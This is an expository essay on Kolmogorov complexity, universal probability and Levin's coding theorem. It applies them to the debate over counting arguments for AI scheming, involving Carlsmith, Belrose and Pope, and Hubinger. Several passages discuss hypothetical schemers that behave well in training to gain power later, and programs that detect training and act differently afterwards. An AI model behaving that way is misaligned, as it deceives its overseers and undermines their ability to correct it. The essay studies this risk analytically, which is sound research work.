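# Counting programs: why an output with many programs has a short one, and what this does to counting arguments for scheming

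## Programs, shortest programs and the counting argument for scheming

Algorithmic information theory is a branch of mathematics that measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One of its central theorems relates that length to the total number of programs, short and long, that produce the object. The theorem matters for AI safety because a well-known argument about advanced AI systems relies on counting possible systems, which can be counted as programs.

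A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because this serves a longer-term goal of its own. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the word slightly more narrowly, for models that seek high reward in training so that they or other AIs can gain power later. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that the ordinary training methods of the time would produce a schemer, if the resulting model was goal-directed, aware of its own situation and somewhat better than humans at its work.

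### The counting argument

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, the stretch of activity over which training pushes the model to do well. A model that is not scheming will score highly only if its goal is the coins, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can have nearly any goal, as long as the goal extends beyond the episode and behaving well now helps achieve it. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so, other things equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

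The counting argument compares schemers with non-schemers, which need not be aligned with human wishes. For example, a model that cares only about reward within the episode is not a schemer, but it may still be dangerous.

Carlsmith himself hesitates at the last step, which assumes that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters bit by bit to improve its score, is equally likely to produce any individual high-scoring model. That assumption may be wrong, because a directed process can reach rare outcomes. People build cars, even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car. In an invented example, he supposes that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and that each step of gradient descent at least halves the field of candidates. A hundred extra steps would then make up for the whole imbalance, which is not many in a very large training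 run. He is persuaded more by a looser version of the argument, which he calls "hazy": a model could end up scheming in many ways, nobody has a strong account of why training would avoid all of them, and so the possibility deserves real weight. Critics writing on the AI Optimists blog reject the counting argument outright.

### Functions and programs

It is not obvious what the argument counts. It seems to count goals, but Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the space of possible goals has no clear definition and looks infinite, so he uses "count" loosely to mean a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each part of the space. He adds that a real computer allows only finitely many settings of a neural network's parameters, which one could count literally. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, brings in programs by working with the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm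 that a network implements.

A function specifies only which output goes with each input. A program is one way of computing a function. Take the function that turns a whole number n into the sum of all whole numbers from 1 to n. One program starts at zero and adds 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n. Another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. Given 100, both return 5,050, but the first does a hundred additions, while the second does one addition, one multiplication and one division. The two programs return the same output for every n, so they compute the same function.

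We can make a third program by adding to the first an instruction that stores the number 7 and never uses it. We can keep adding unused instructions forever, so every computable function has infinitely many programs, and we can't compare two functions by counting all their programs. A useful comparison has to limit the length of the programs or give longer ones less weight. The standard theory does the second, halving a program's weight for each extra bit (a 0 or 1) in its text. It starts with the simplest case, a program that takes no input, prints one finite string of bits x, and stops.

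### Universal machines

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the theory starts from a fixed language. It usually models a computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device with a finite table of rules and unlimited tape to write on. Gács points out in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* that such a machine can emulate computers of any known design. A universal machine is a fixed machine that can run any program, given a prefix that specifies which other machine to imitate.

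The mathematician Gregory Chaitin gives the construction in a few lines of *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory*. He numbers all the machines of the relevant kind. His universal machine reads its program from the left until it reaches the first 1. If i zeros came before that 1, it imitates machine i running the rest of the program. For example, a program written for machine 3 runs on the universal machine with 0001 in front of it.

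The prefix adds four bits in this example and i + 1 bits in general. The added length depends on which machine one imitates, not on the program or its output. Between everyday programming languages, a compiler serves as the prefix. Results in this field therefore hold "up to a constant", meaning that the error may depend on the machine but not on the object described. How far one can ignore that constant is a real question for arguments about scheming.

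### Programs that mark their own end

The theory also requires programs to be prefix-free, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another. Without this restriction, 0, 00 and 000 could all be valid programs, and two programs sent in a row as 0000 could be read either as 00 and 00 or as 0 and 000. A prefix-free program marks its own end, so the machine reads one bit at a time and stops as soon as the bits it has read form a complete program.

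Marking the end of a string takes relatively few extra bits. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a survey for philosophers, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) first describe a crude method, which puts n ones and a zero in front of a string of n bits. The string 101 becomes 1110101, and a reader who counts the ones knows how many bits to expect after the zero. This roughly doubles the length. Applying the same method only to the number that states the length reduces the overhead to about twice the base-2 logarithm of n, or some forty bits for a string of a million bits.

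Prefix-free words compete for room. The four words below form a prefix-free code.

| Word | Length in bits | 2^(-length) | Its piece of the line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 3/4 to 7/8 |
| 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 7/8 to 1 |

If we toss a fair coin repeatedly, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the probability that the sequence begins with 110 is 1/8. In general, the probability that it begins with a given word is 2^(-length). No sequence can begin with two different words of the code, because the shorter word would then be a prefix of the longer. The probabilities of beginning with each of the four words therefore add up to at most 1. The same reasoning proves the Kraft inequality: for any prefix-free set of programs, even an infinite one, the sum of 2^(-length) is at most 1.

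In the table the sum is exactly 1, so the code is full, meaning that any further word would either start with one of the four words or be the beginning of one. Shorter words take up more of the sum, and the word 0 alone takes up half.

The converse also holds: for any list of lengths for which the sum is at most 1, there is a prefix-free code with exactly those lengths. Gács proves this by dividing up the line from 0 to 1. He goes through the lengths from short to long and, starting at the left, cuts off adjacent pieces of size 2^(-length). Each piece then corresponds to one binary word. The lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 reproduce the table. So a mathematician can choose lengths for the programs for various outputs, check that the sum is at most 1, and know that a machine with such programs exists.

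### K(x) and m(x)

K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest prefix-free program that outputs x on the chosen universal machine. It is small for regular strings. For example, a program that prints ten thousand ones needs only a few fixed instructions and the number 10,000, which takes fourteen binary digits. A string of ten thousand coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the string itself, because there are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, and so fewer than 2^m strings that such programs can output. Among strings of the same length, fewer than one in a thousand have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

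No algorithm computes K(x) for every x. We can run more programs for longer to look for shorter ones that print x. The length of the shortest found so far is an upper bound on K(x), and it eventually reaches K(x). But there is no general way to know when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might later print x.

The second quantity, the universal probability m(x), covers all the programs for x. It is the probability that the universal machine outputs x when fair coin tosses supply its program. Each program comes up with probability 2^(-length), so m(x) is the sum of 2^(-length) over all programs for x. There are infinitely many such programs, but by the Kraft inequality the sum is at most 1.

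Consider a toy machine whose programs are the words in the table. It prints A on 0, prints B on 10 and on 110, and runs forever on 111. The shortest program for A has one bit and the shortest for B has two, so K(A) = 1 and K(B) = 2. If coin tosses choose the bits of the program, the machine prints A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and nothing with probability 1/8. The probabilities of the outputs therefore add up to 7/8, and on a universal machine they also add up to less than 1.

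Several people developed these ideas independently. Ray Solomonoff was first, with work on prediction from 1960 onwards. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) gave sequences prior probabilities based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce them. Andrei Kolmogorov introduced the complexity measure in 1965 to capture the information and randomness in a single object, and Chaitin followed in 1966. Under the early definitions, many relations between the quantities held only with an error about as large as the logarithm of the complexity. Levin recalls in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* that this was enough to distort the results. Self-delimiting programs removed the error. Leonid Levin, who studied these questions in Kolmogorov's circle, had introduced the universal measure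 with Alexander Zvonkin in 1970, and *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth)* (Levin, 1974) revised the definition of information. Chaitin independently found some of the same results and published them in 1975.

The shortest program for x, whose length is K(x), is one of the programs that m(x) sums over, so m(x) is at least 2^(-K(x)). But m(x) might be far larger. Suppose an output's shortest program has 1,000 bits, but the output also has 2^900 different programs of 1,100 bits each. The shortest program contributes 2^(-1000) to the probability, while the long ones together contribute 2^(-200), which is larger by a factor of 2^800. Neither the definitions nor the Kraft inequality obviously rules out such a case, and if it could arise, the number of programs could matter more than the length of the shortest. The counting argument for scheming relies on a similar idea, that a great many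 possibilities outweigh a few. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes it from simplicity arguments, which hold that a kind of model is likely because it has a shorter description and training favours short descriptions.

The case cannot arise for the outputs of programs. By Levin's coding theorem, K(x) equals -log2 m(x) up to a constant that does not depend on x, so an output with that many programs must also have one of about 200 bits. Counting programs therefore gives nearly the same result as measuring simplicity.

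## How unused bits make short programs numerous

The easy half of the coding theorem is that an output with a short program has a high universal probability. We can show this by counting the bits that the program leaves unused. The other half, that an output with many programs has a short one, is much harder to prove.

### Counting tapes

Suppose a universal machine reads its program from a tape of exactly n bits, starting at the left and stopping where the program ends. If the program has p bits, the remaining n - p bits do not affect the output. There are 2^(n-p) ways to fill them, so 2^(n-p) different tapes make the machine run the same program. Bits that do not affect what a program does are called padding. Comments in an ordinary programming language are also padding.

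The program count of an output is the number of n-bit tapes that produce it. To find it, we add up 2^(n-p) over all the output's programs of at most n bits, where p is the length of each program in bits. This never counts a tape twice, because no tape can begin with two different programs.

Take the toy machine that prints A on 0, prints B on 10 and on 110, and runs forever on 111.

| Bits on the tape | All tapes | Tapes that print A | Tapes that print B | Share of B |
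|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3/8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 384 | 3/8 |

Neither program for B fits on a one-bit tape. The shorter one fits on a two-bit tape, and either fits on a three-bit tape. Each bit after the third doubles both the number of tapes that output B and the total number of tapes, so B's share stays at 3/8, which is m(B).

A program of p bits takes up 2^(n-p) of the 2^n tapes of length n, which is a share of 2^(-p) however long the tapes are. Lengthening the tapes keeps the existing shares and adds those of programs that did not fit before. On a universal machine every output x has infinitely many programs, so the share of tapes that produce x keeps growing as the tapes get longer. By the Kraft inequality this share never exceeds 1, so it approaches a limit, the sum of 2^(-p) over all programs for x, which is the universal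 probability m(x).

The shortest program for x has a share of 2^(-K(x)) by itself, so m(x) is at least that large. This half of the theorem doesn't need a constant. If an output has a 20-bit program, at least one in every 1,048,576 tapes produces it, however long the tapes are.

### A line and a lookup table

Now suppose a model has to learn a rule that assigns a whole number from 0 to 1,023 to each of 70 inputs. In training it sees 40 of the answers, and they lie on a straight line. We can treat the full list of 70 answers as the output of a program and ask which 1,000-bit tapes produce a list that agrees with the training data. (The program lengths that follow are invented round numbers.)

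One program computes the line and takes up 100 bits of a 1,000-bit tape. The other 900 bits can have any value, so 2^900 tapes run this program. Another program memorises the data. It has 100 bits of instructions and a table of the 40 known answers at ten bits each, and it prints 0 for the 30 inputs that did not occur in training. It takes up 500 bits in all and leaves 500 unused, so 2^500 tapes run it. The program that computes the line therefore runs on 2^400 times as many tapes as the one that memorises the data.

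But there are many other ways to memorise the data. Instead of printing 0, the program could read 300 more bits from the tape, ten for each unseen input, and print the numbers they encode. That gives 2^300 programs that fit the training data perfectly, compared with one program for the line.

Each of these programs has 800 bits, however, and leaves only 200 free. It accounts for 2^200 tapes, and the whole family accounts for 2^300 times 2^200, or 2^500. This is exactly as many as the single memoriser that printed zeros. Every extra bit that doubles the number of memorisers also halves the number of tapes for each of them. The family's share depends only on the 500 bits that all its members have in common. (One of the 2^300 programs happens to continue the line. It adds 2^200 tapes to the line's 2^900, which makes no noticeable difference.)

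Counting lists of answers instead of tapes reverses the result, because only one of the 2^300 lists that agree with the training data is the line. The sum over tapes was easy because the memorisers share a beginning. When many long programs print the same output but have no common beginning, the sum requires the hard half of the theorem.

### The parody about overfitting

One dispute over the counting argument for scheming depended on this difference. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), on the AI Optimists blog, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope try to refute the argument with a parody about overfitting. A network overfits when it matches its training data but fails on new data. In the parody, a network must compute a fairly specific function to generalise, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on new data. On this reasoning, there are "more" overfitting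 networks, so, other things equal, one should expect training to produce one.

They quantify this with a network that other researchers had trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 times 10,000, or 100 million, problems and 19,999 possible sums. That makes 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every problem, a number with over 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems. Fixing those 992 answers still leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions with a perfect training score. The proportion of these functions that get more than half of the other problems right is so small that their high-precision software rounded it to zero, but networks trained this way still generalised.

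The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can express more functions, but wider networks usually generalise better. Networks can represent functions that generalise badly, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why the parody fails. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. These networks scored almost perfectly in training but no better than chance on new examples, and their parameters were usually close to those of networks that generalise.

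So the count of functions gives a badly wrong prediction. The authors conclude that counting arguments in this field are generally unsound, including the one for scheming. Carlsmith disagrees in the comments on the essay. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, we can reasonably think he probably ate Chinese food. Then we learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. The count misled us about Bob's leisure, but this is hardly a reason to ignore the number of restaurants. Carlsmith thinks it would likewise have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had seen the results. He accepts that evidence about what gradient descent actually favours could quickly outweigh a count.

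Another commenter argues that researchers use gradient descent because it generalises well, so a counting argument might fail for overfitting and still work for properties that nobody selected for. Both replies treat this failure as an exception. It is also possible that the parody counted the wrong things.

### Putting the padding back

Belrose and Pope mention in a footnote that writing down one of their mappings would take about 179 megabytes, or 1.4 billion bits. The count of functions ignores this length. A program that reads all 100 million answers directly off a random tape, with every possible answer equally likely, gets the 992 training problems right with probability 1/19,999^992, or about 2^(-14,173). If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, a random tape begins with it with probability 2^(-1000). Addition is then more than 2^13,000 times as likely as getting the training problems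 right by reading random answers, even though it is only one of the 19,999^99,999,008 functions that fit the data.

Hubinger made the same point in the comments with an exercise for the reader, who has to find the faulty step in an argument. The argument starts from a finite set of points on a line and a universal prior, which is a set of initial probabilities that comes from feeding random bits to a universal machine. It continues:

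1. There is only one way to implement a line.
2. A program that memorises the points can do anything it likes elsewhere.
3. So there are more ways to memorise, and memorising has the greater total probability.
4. So a learner will memorise the points.

According to Hubinger, the parody is meant to show that the fault lies in the third step, where a count turns into a probability. He thinks that step is fine and the first is false. A line has a great many programs, because one can take the simplest and keep adding comments or other useless bits.

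Memorising programs can also contain comments, but they have less room for them on a tape of fixed length. Hubinger's general example compares a short program with one that needs twice as many bits for its basic logic, plus m more to specify its behaviour on unseen inputs. If the short program has 100 bits and m is 300, the longer one needs a tape of 500 bits. The family of longer programs, one for each setting of the m bits, then covers 2^300 tapes, while the short program leaves 400 bits free and covers 2^400.

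A further comment on the essay applies this to a network with one megabyte of memory, assuming for simplicity that the memory works like a file of Python code. If a lookup table of the training data takes up half a megabyte, the other four million bits can hold anything, which gives 2^4,000,000 possible networks. A simple algorithm might need only a kilobyte, leaving 999 kilobytes for meaningless comments, which gives 2^7,992,000 networks. The free memory may even hold data that would change the network's behaviour in some new situation. During training, such data are equivalent to comments as long as they have no effect.

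The commenter adds that a program could also follow the sensible algorithm in training and do something else afterwards. It would need extra code to detect whether it is in training, which leaves less room for padding. If the test problems closely resemble the training problems, this may take a lot of code, and such programs are then rare. If a simple check is enough, they are not especially rare, and counting programs gives little reason to rule out strange behaviour on new inputs.

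Hubinger also objected that the essay's reasoning did not correspond to any well-defined mathematical object. Belrose answered that she had enumerated functions on a finite set, not analysed bit strings. She is right, since the set of functions is well defined and we can give each function the same probability. But Hubinger has the stronger argument about what follows. The parody shows that counting functions fails to predict how networks generalise, but a count that includes padding gives the correct answer in the same case, so the failure of the first count is not evidence against the second. The correct answer is not strong evidence for the second count either, since any method that sufficiently favours simple rules would give it. It also leaves open whether the parameters of a real network behave like bits on a tape.

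### Are fair coin flips an indifference principle?

Belrose and Pope trace the error in both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that every possible outcome should get the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. They object that the results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. One can give any event a probability of 50% by dividing the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't". The principle does work for coins and dice, but only because people make them to be fair.

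Hubinger replied that his version is indifferent across all infinite bit strings. Belrose called this a misnomer. She wrote that no probability measure can add up to 1 and give every infinite bit string the same probability, and that Hubinger was actually weighting programs by length, which builds in a strong assumption in favour of short ones. Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from assuming only that each new bit the machine reads is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Belrose said she knew the derivation, and attributed the preference for short programs to the requirement that programs halt, which no algorithm can check in general. She allowed that the disagreement might be partly about words.

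Her claim of impossibility is wrong if taken literally. The total would be infinite if every infinite string had the same positive probability, but the standard uniform measure gives each single infinite string probability zero, and its total is 1. It assigns probabilities as fair coin tosses do. *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) starts from this measure. Similarly, when we pick a random point on the line from 0 to 1, every point has probability zero, and every piece of the line has a probability equal to its length.

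Her account of where the preference comes from also fails, and Hubinger is right about the derivation. We can easily tell which programs halt on the toy machine, yet half of all tapes still begin with the program 0, while an eighth begin with 110. Every tape has the same weight, and the machine ignores whatever follows a complete program. Every tape that begins with a program therefore runs that program, and more tapes begin with a short program than with a long one.

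Belrose is right, though, that this doesn't make the result neutral. Weighting all tapes equally gives outputs very unequal weights. In the example with 70 inputs, giving every 1,000-bit tape the same probability makes the line 2^400 times as likely as all the memorisers in the family together. Giving every list that fits the data the same probability instead makes the line one of 2^300 equally likely possibilities. Each choice is "indifferent" about something, so calling a choice indifferent is not enough to justify using it over the other. Applying the count of tapes to training requires a reason to think that gradient descent resembles filling a tape with coin tosses.

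The appeal to indifference is as old as the theory. Solomonoff's 1964 paper, which Sterkenburg quotes, treats all inputs of the same length as equally probable because there is no reason to prefer one to another. Sterkenburg then proves a theorem that weakens this justification. Universal machines fed by a fair coin yield exactly the same collection of priors as universal machines fed by any other random source, provided that an algorithm can compute the source's probabilities and no single infinite sequence has a positive probability. For example, suppose a biased coin lands heads two thirds of the time. For every universal machine with a fair coin, there is another with the biased coin that gives each output the same probability as the first machine does.

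A simple trick suggests why. A machine can read the biased flips in pairs, treat heads-tails as a 1 and tails-heads as a 0, and discard matching pairs. Heads-tails and tails-heads are equally likely whatever the bias, so the machine gets fair bits from an unfair coin. The actual proof uses a different construction, which ensures that the new machine is still universal. Sterkenburg concludes that the fair coin is "only circumstantial" and that its fairness cannot justify the resulting prior.

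The substantive assumptions therefore lie in the choice of machine, which determines which outputs have short programs. Hubinger leaves that choice open in his reply. He would look for a universal machine whose prior generalises about as well as trained networks do, which has to be judged from evidence about networks.

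## The coding theorem: an output with many programs has a short one

Padding accounts for programs that begin with the same short program and continue with bits that do nothing. But an output could have many long programs that don't begin the same way, because they compute it differently. In an earlier example, an output x had a shortest program of 1,000 bits and 2^900 other programs of 1,100 bits each.

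### Listing the outputs

A short argument shows that x must have a much shorter description. We run all 2^1100 strings of 1,100 bits as programs, in parallel, and add an output to a list as soon as 2^900 of them have printed it. Each string prints at most one output, so the list never has more than 2^1100 / 2^900 = 2^200 entries, and 200 bits are enough to give the position of x. A program for x needs this position, the numbers 1,100 and 900, and instructions for making the list. It can run without determining which strings halt, because it stops when the list reaches the position of x.

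If 2^k strings of n bits print x, then n - k bits are enough to give the position of x on the list. The description is shorter because it doesn't have to specify which of the 2^k programs to run. If we pad the position with leading zeros to exactly n - k bits, we can read n - k from its length, and the program only has to include k as well. This takes about twenty bits for k = 900, and the number of bits grows with the logarithm of k.

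The argument works even for plain programs, which don't mark their own end because the machine is given their length separately. But the number of extra bits grows with k. The argument also covers only programs of a single length, while m(x) adds up programs of all lengths. Levin's coding theorem solves both problems.

### The theorem and its proof

For every universal machine there is a number c such that every finite output x satisfies

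-log2 m(x) ≤ K(x) ≤ -log2 m(x) + c.

The left inequality follows from padding. To prove the right one, we build a decoder, a machine with a short codeword for every probable output. The universal machine then simulates the decoder.

We want to give each x a codeword of about -log2 m(x) bits. The Kraft inequality guarantees enough room for these codewords, because the probabilities add up to at most 1. But no algorithm computes m(x). We can only find programs for x one after another and watch their total probability grow, so we have to assign codewords before we know how probable x is.

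Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin (2017), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness*, compare the task to managing a computer's memory. Each process needs a single unbroken block, asks for more from time to time, and never gives any back. If the manager assigned a new block at every small increase, the abandoned blocks would soon fill the memory. The remedy is to assign a new block only when a request passes the next power of two. The decoder does the same with codewords, in a construction that is essentially Chaitin's:

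1. Run all programs in parallel. At stage t, run the first t bit strings for t steps each. Every program that halts at all will halt at some stage.
2. Keep a running total for each output. When a program of p bits halts and prints x, add 2^(-p) to the total for x. The total never exceeds m(x), and it eventually comes as close to m(x) as we like.
3. Whenever the total for x first exceeds 2^(-k), for a whole number k, request a codeword of k + 1 bits for x. If the total passes several such thresholds at once, make a request only for the highest.
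4. Assign codewords in the order in which the requests arrive, so that no codeword is the beginning of another.
5. To decode a codeword, repeat steps 1 to 4 from the start until the procedure assigns that codeword, and print the output it belongs to.

We have to check that the codewords fit. Let 2^(-N) be the highest threshold that the total for x ever exceeds. The codewords for x all have different lengths, and the shortest has N + 1 bits. So the sum of 2^(-length) over them is at most 2^(-N-1) + 2^(-N-2) + ..., which equals 2^(-N) and is less than m(x). The values of m(x) over all outputs add up to at most 1, so the requests satisfy the Kraft inequality. In step 3 we request k + 1 bits instead of k to leave room for the longer codewords that x received earlier.

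It is less clear that we can assign codewords as the requests come in. The earlier construction sorted the lengths from short to long, but now we don't know which lengths will come next, and a careless choice can leave no codeword for a later request. Suppose the requests are for two bits, two bits and one bit, which together fill the line from 0 to 1 exactly. If we answer the first two with 00 and 10, no one-bit codeword remains, because 0 and 1 each begin a codeword already in use.

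Chaitin avoids this by assigning the first available word of the requested length, in the order 000, 001, 010 and so on. In the example he would assign 00, 01 and 1. Shen and colleagues describe an equivalent rule using the line from 0 to 1, where a codeword of L bits takes a piece of size 2^(-L). They keep the free part of the line divided into pieces whose sizes are all different powers of 1/2. If a request needs a piece of size w and one is free, they assign it. Otherwise they take the smallest larger free piece, of size v, and cut it into pieces of size w, w, 2w, 4w and so on up to v/2. They assign the first of these and keep the others free. The free pieces still all have different sizes, because none of the existing ones had size w or a size between w and v.

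A request could fail only if every free piece were smaller than w. Since the free pieces are different powers of 1/2, they would then add up to less than w, and the requests would violate the Kraft inequality. Chaitin credits a proof along these lines to Nicholas Pippenger.

The final codeword for x is the shortest, and the thresholds bound its length. Since m(x) is at most 2^(-N+1), N is at most -log2 m(x) + 1. The codeword has N + 1 bits, so its length is at most -log2 m(x) + 2.

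The decoder is a legitimate prefix-free machine. It reads a further bit only when the bits it has read are the beginning of a longer codeword that the procedure has already assigned. A universal machine can therefore imitate it after reading a fixed prefix of, let us say, d bits. This gives x a program of at most -log2 m(x) + 2 + d bits, which proves the theorem with c = d + 2. (On a machine that is not universal, the last step can fail.)

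The prefix contains only the instructions for the five steps, which are the same for every x. It contains no table of probabilities, so the decoder repeats the whole search each time it runs. This can take an enormous amount of time, but running time does not affect K(x).

### A small case

A toy machine prints Y on the one-bit program 0 and Z on 24 seven-bit programs, scattered among the 64 seven-bit words that begin with 1. It prints nothing else. Then m(Y) = 1/2 and m(Z) = 24/128 = 3/16. In this example, the program for Y halts just after the third program for Z, and the procedure makes seven requests.

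| Program that halts | Running total for its output | Threshold exceeded | Codeword assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st for Z | 1/128 | 1/256 | 000000000 |
| 2nd for Z | 2/128 | 1/128 | 00000001 |
| 3rd for Z | 3/128 | 1/64 | 0000001 |
| The one for Y | 1/2 | 1/4 | 001 |
| 5th for Z | 5/128 | 1/32 | 000001 |
| 9th for Z | 9/128 | 1/16 | 00001 |
| 17th for Z | 17/128 | 1/8 | 0001 |

The remaining seven programs for Z raise its total to 24/128, still below the next threshold of 1/4. Z therefore gets a four-bit codeword, although none of its original programs was shorter than seven bits. Given 0001, the decoder runs all the programs again until the 17th program for Z has halted, and then prints Z. It doesn't need a record of which 24 of the 64 words were programs for Z.

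Y had only one program and gains nothing. Its codeword has three bits, two more than that program. On a universal machine, each codeword also needs the prefix for the decoder, so the three bits saved on Z would not make up for the added length. When an output has far more programs, the saving can far exceed the length of the prefix. For the output with 2^900 programs of 1,100 bits, the total exceeds 2^(-200), so the codeword has at most 201 bits.

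### Programs close to the shortest

The theorem also limits how many programs can be nearly as short as the shortest. Suppose x has M programs of at most K(x) + r bits. Each adds at least 2^(-K(x)-r) to m(x), and by the coding theorem m(x) is at most 2^(-K(x)+c). So M is at most 2^(r+c). Chaitin states this bound as an immediate consequence of the theorem. For r = 0, it means that no output has more than 2^c shortest programs, however complex the output is.

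Padding a program with comments does not break this limit. A programmer can add r bits of comments in 2^r ways, but a prefix-free program also has to mark where the comment ends, which takes extra bits. Each of the 2^r commented programs is therefore more than r bits longer than the original.

The theorem also limits how much an output's other programs can outweigh its shortest one. The shortest program contributes 2^(-K(x)) to m(x), which is at least 2^(-c) times m(x). All the other programs together therefore contribute at most 2^c - 1 times as much as the shortest one, and this limit is the same for every output.

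### Three ways of counting

The number of programs for x depends on what counts as a program. Suppose we count every n-bit tape that outputs x, including tapes with bits the machine never reads. If n is at least K(x), there are at least 2^(n-K(x)) such tapes, because the shortest program for x can be followed by any n-K(x) bits. There are at most 2^n times m(x), which by the coding theorem is at most 2^(n-K(x)+c) for some constant c. So for n at least K(x), the count is 2^(n-K(x)) up to a constant factor.

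We could instead count only the prefix-free programs of exactly n bits, with no unused tape after them. There are usually fewer of these, because a program that marks its own end at bit n also determines n. Let K(x,n) be the length of the shortest program that prints both x and n. Gács proves that the number of these programs that print x is at most about 2^(n-K(x,n)).

To see why, take a machine that runs each program as the universal machine does, but prints the program's length next to its output. If its input bits are coin tosses, it prints the pair (x, n) with probability 2^(-n) times the number of n-bit programs for x. The universal machine can simulate this machine, so the pair's universal probability is at least a fixed fraction of that probability. By the coding theorem, the pair's universal probability is also at most 2^(-K(x,n)+c). Combining these two bounds gives the limit.

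Gács also shows that there are about this many programs if n is large enough to leave room. We start with the shortest program for the pair x and n and fill the remaining places with arbitrary bits. This program computes n as well as x, so the machine can use n to determine where the filler ends.

The difference between the two counts is small. Up to a constant, K(x,n) is at least K(x) and at most K(x) plus the length of a description of n, which is about forty bits when n is a million. When n equals K(x), describing n adds only a constant number of bits, because a machine that has read the shortest program for x can measure its length.

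Plain programs need no end marker, so neither formula fits their number. The argument from the list of outputs applies to them instead, and it gives a shorter description but with a logarithmic error.

| What we count | How many there are for x | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Tapes of n bits | About 2^(n-K(x)) | A constant factor |
| Prefix-free programs of exactly n bits | At most about 2^(n-K(x,n)) | A constant factor |
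| Plain programs of exactly n bits | If there are 2^k, x has a description of about n - k bits | A number of bits that grows with the logarithm of k |

### Outputs when something else is known

The proof hardly changes if every program can also read a fixed string y. We run all programs with access to y and keep the same running totals, and the resulting decoder can also read y. An output that is probable when programs can read y therefore has a short program that reads y.

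Ordinary probability theory defines conditional probability differently, as the probability of x and y together divided by the probability of y alone. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (Vitányi, 2012) proves that the coding theorem fails for this definition, with an error that can grow with the length of y. Chaitin avoids this by giving the machine the shortest program for y instead of y itself, which makes the two kinds of probability agree up to a constant factor. The shortest program contains slightly more information than y, because its length is K(y), which no algorithm can compute from y in general.

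### How large is the constant?

Several textbooks give very small values for the constant. The error is 2 bits in the proof by Shen and colleagues and 4 bits in Gács's proof. These values apply to the decoder and don't include the length of the prefix that a universal machine needs to imitate it.

The same confusion came up on a mailing list for algorithmic information theory. Leuenberger (2024), in *Relaxing Levin's Coding Theorem*, had found a constant of 4 bits in the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. He objected that it held for a contrived machine and asked whether anyone had estimated it for a simple machine.

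A contrived machine can achieve such a number. Given any universal machine, we can build a second one that runs the old machine on the rest of its tape if the first bit is 1, and runs the decoder if the first bit is 0. The new machine is still universal, and the prefix for the decoder is a single bit. No output is more probable on the new machine than on the old one, because the decoder gives each output less probability than the old machine did. So on the new machine K(x) is at most -log2 m(x) + 3 for every x. This proof is valid for that machine, but it doesn't apply to a language that does not have the decoder built in.

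The computer scientist John Tromp replied to Leuenberger that few people have specified a universal machine in enough detail to work out such constants. Chaitin did so for a version of the programming language LISP, and wrote programs for some of his theorems, but not for the coding theorem. For comparison, Tromp cited a simpler result, that we can combine the shortest program for x with a program that computes y from that shortest program to get one that prints both x and y. Combining them takes 2,872 extra bits in Chaitin's LISP and 784 in Tromp's own language, the binary lambda calculus. Tromp expected a LISP program for the coding theorem to be far larger than 2,872 bits.

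Leuenberger later wrote that he had found a more direct proof, with a constant about as large as the one for combining programs, but he did not post the proof in the discussion. The thread therefore contains no worked-out value for the constant in any language not designed for the purpose. The best available guess is several hundred to several thousand bits.

If the prefix has 784 bits, the output with 2^900 long programs has a program of 201 + 784 = 985 bits, only 15 bits shorter than the 1,000-bit program in the example. If the prefix has 2,872 bits, the theorem does not rule out the example. A constant of 784 bits would allow the long programs to outweigh the shortest by a factor of nearly 2^784.

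The constant does not grow with the length of the programs, however. Suppose every length in the example is a thousand times larger, so that x has a shortest program of a million bits and another 2^900,000 programs of 1.1 million bits. The codeword then has at most 200,001 bits, and adding a prefix of 2,872 bits brings the total to 202,873. This is less than a million, so the larger example is impossible on either machine. The known constants are also only upper limits, which come from the length of a particular decoder. The real difference between K(x) and -log2 m(x) may be much smaller for most or all outputs.

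### Is having many programs another way of being simple?

In *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that the length of the shortest program, K, is a bad measure of simplicity. He proposed replacing it with "alt-complexity", which is -log2 of the total probability of all the programs for a function. On this measure, two 17-bit programs count as much as one 16-bit program, and 256 programs of equal length count as much as one program eight bits shorter.

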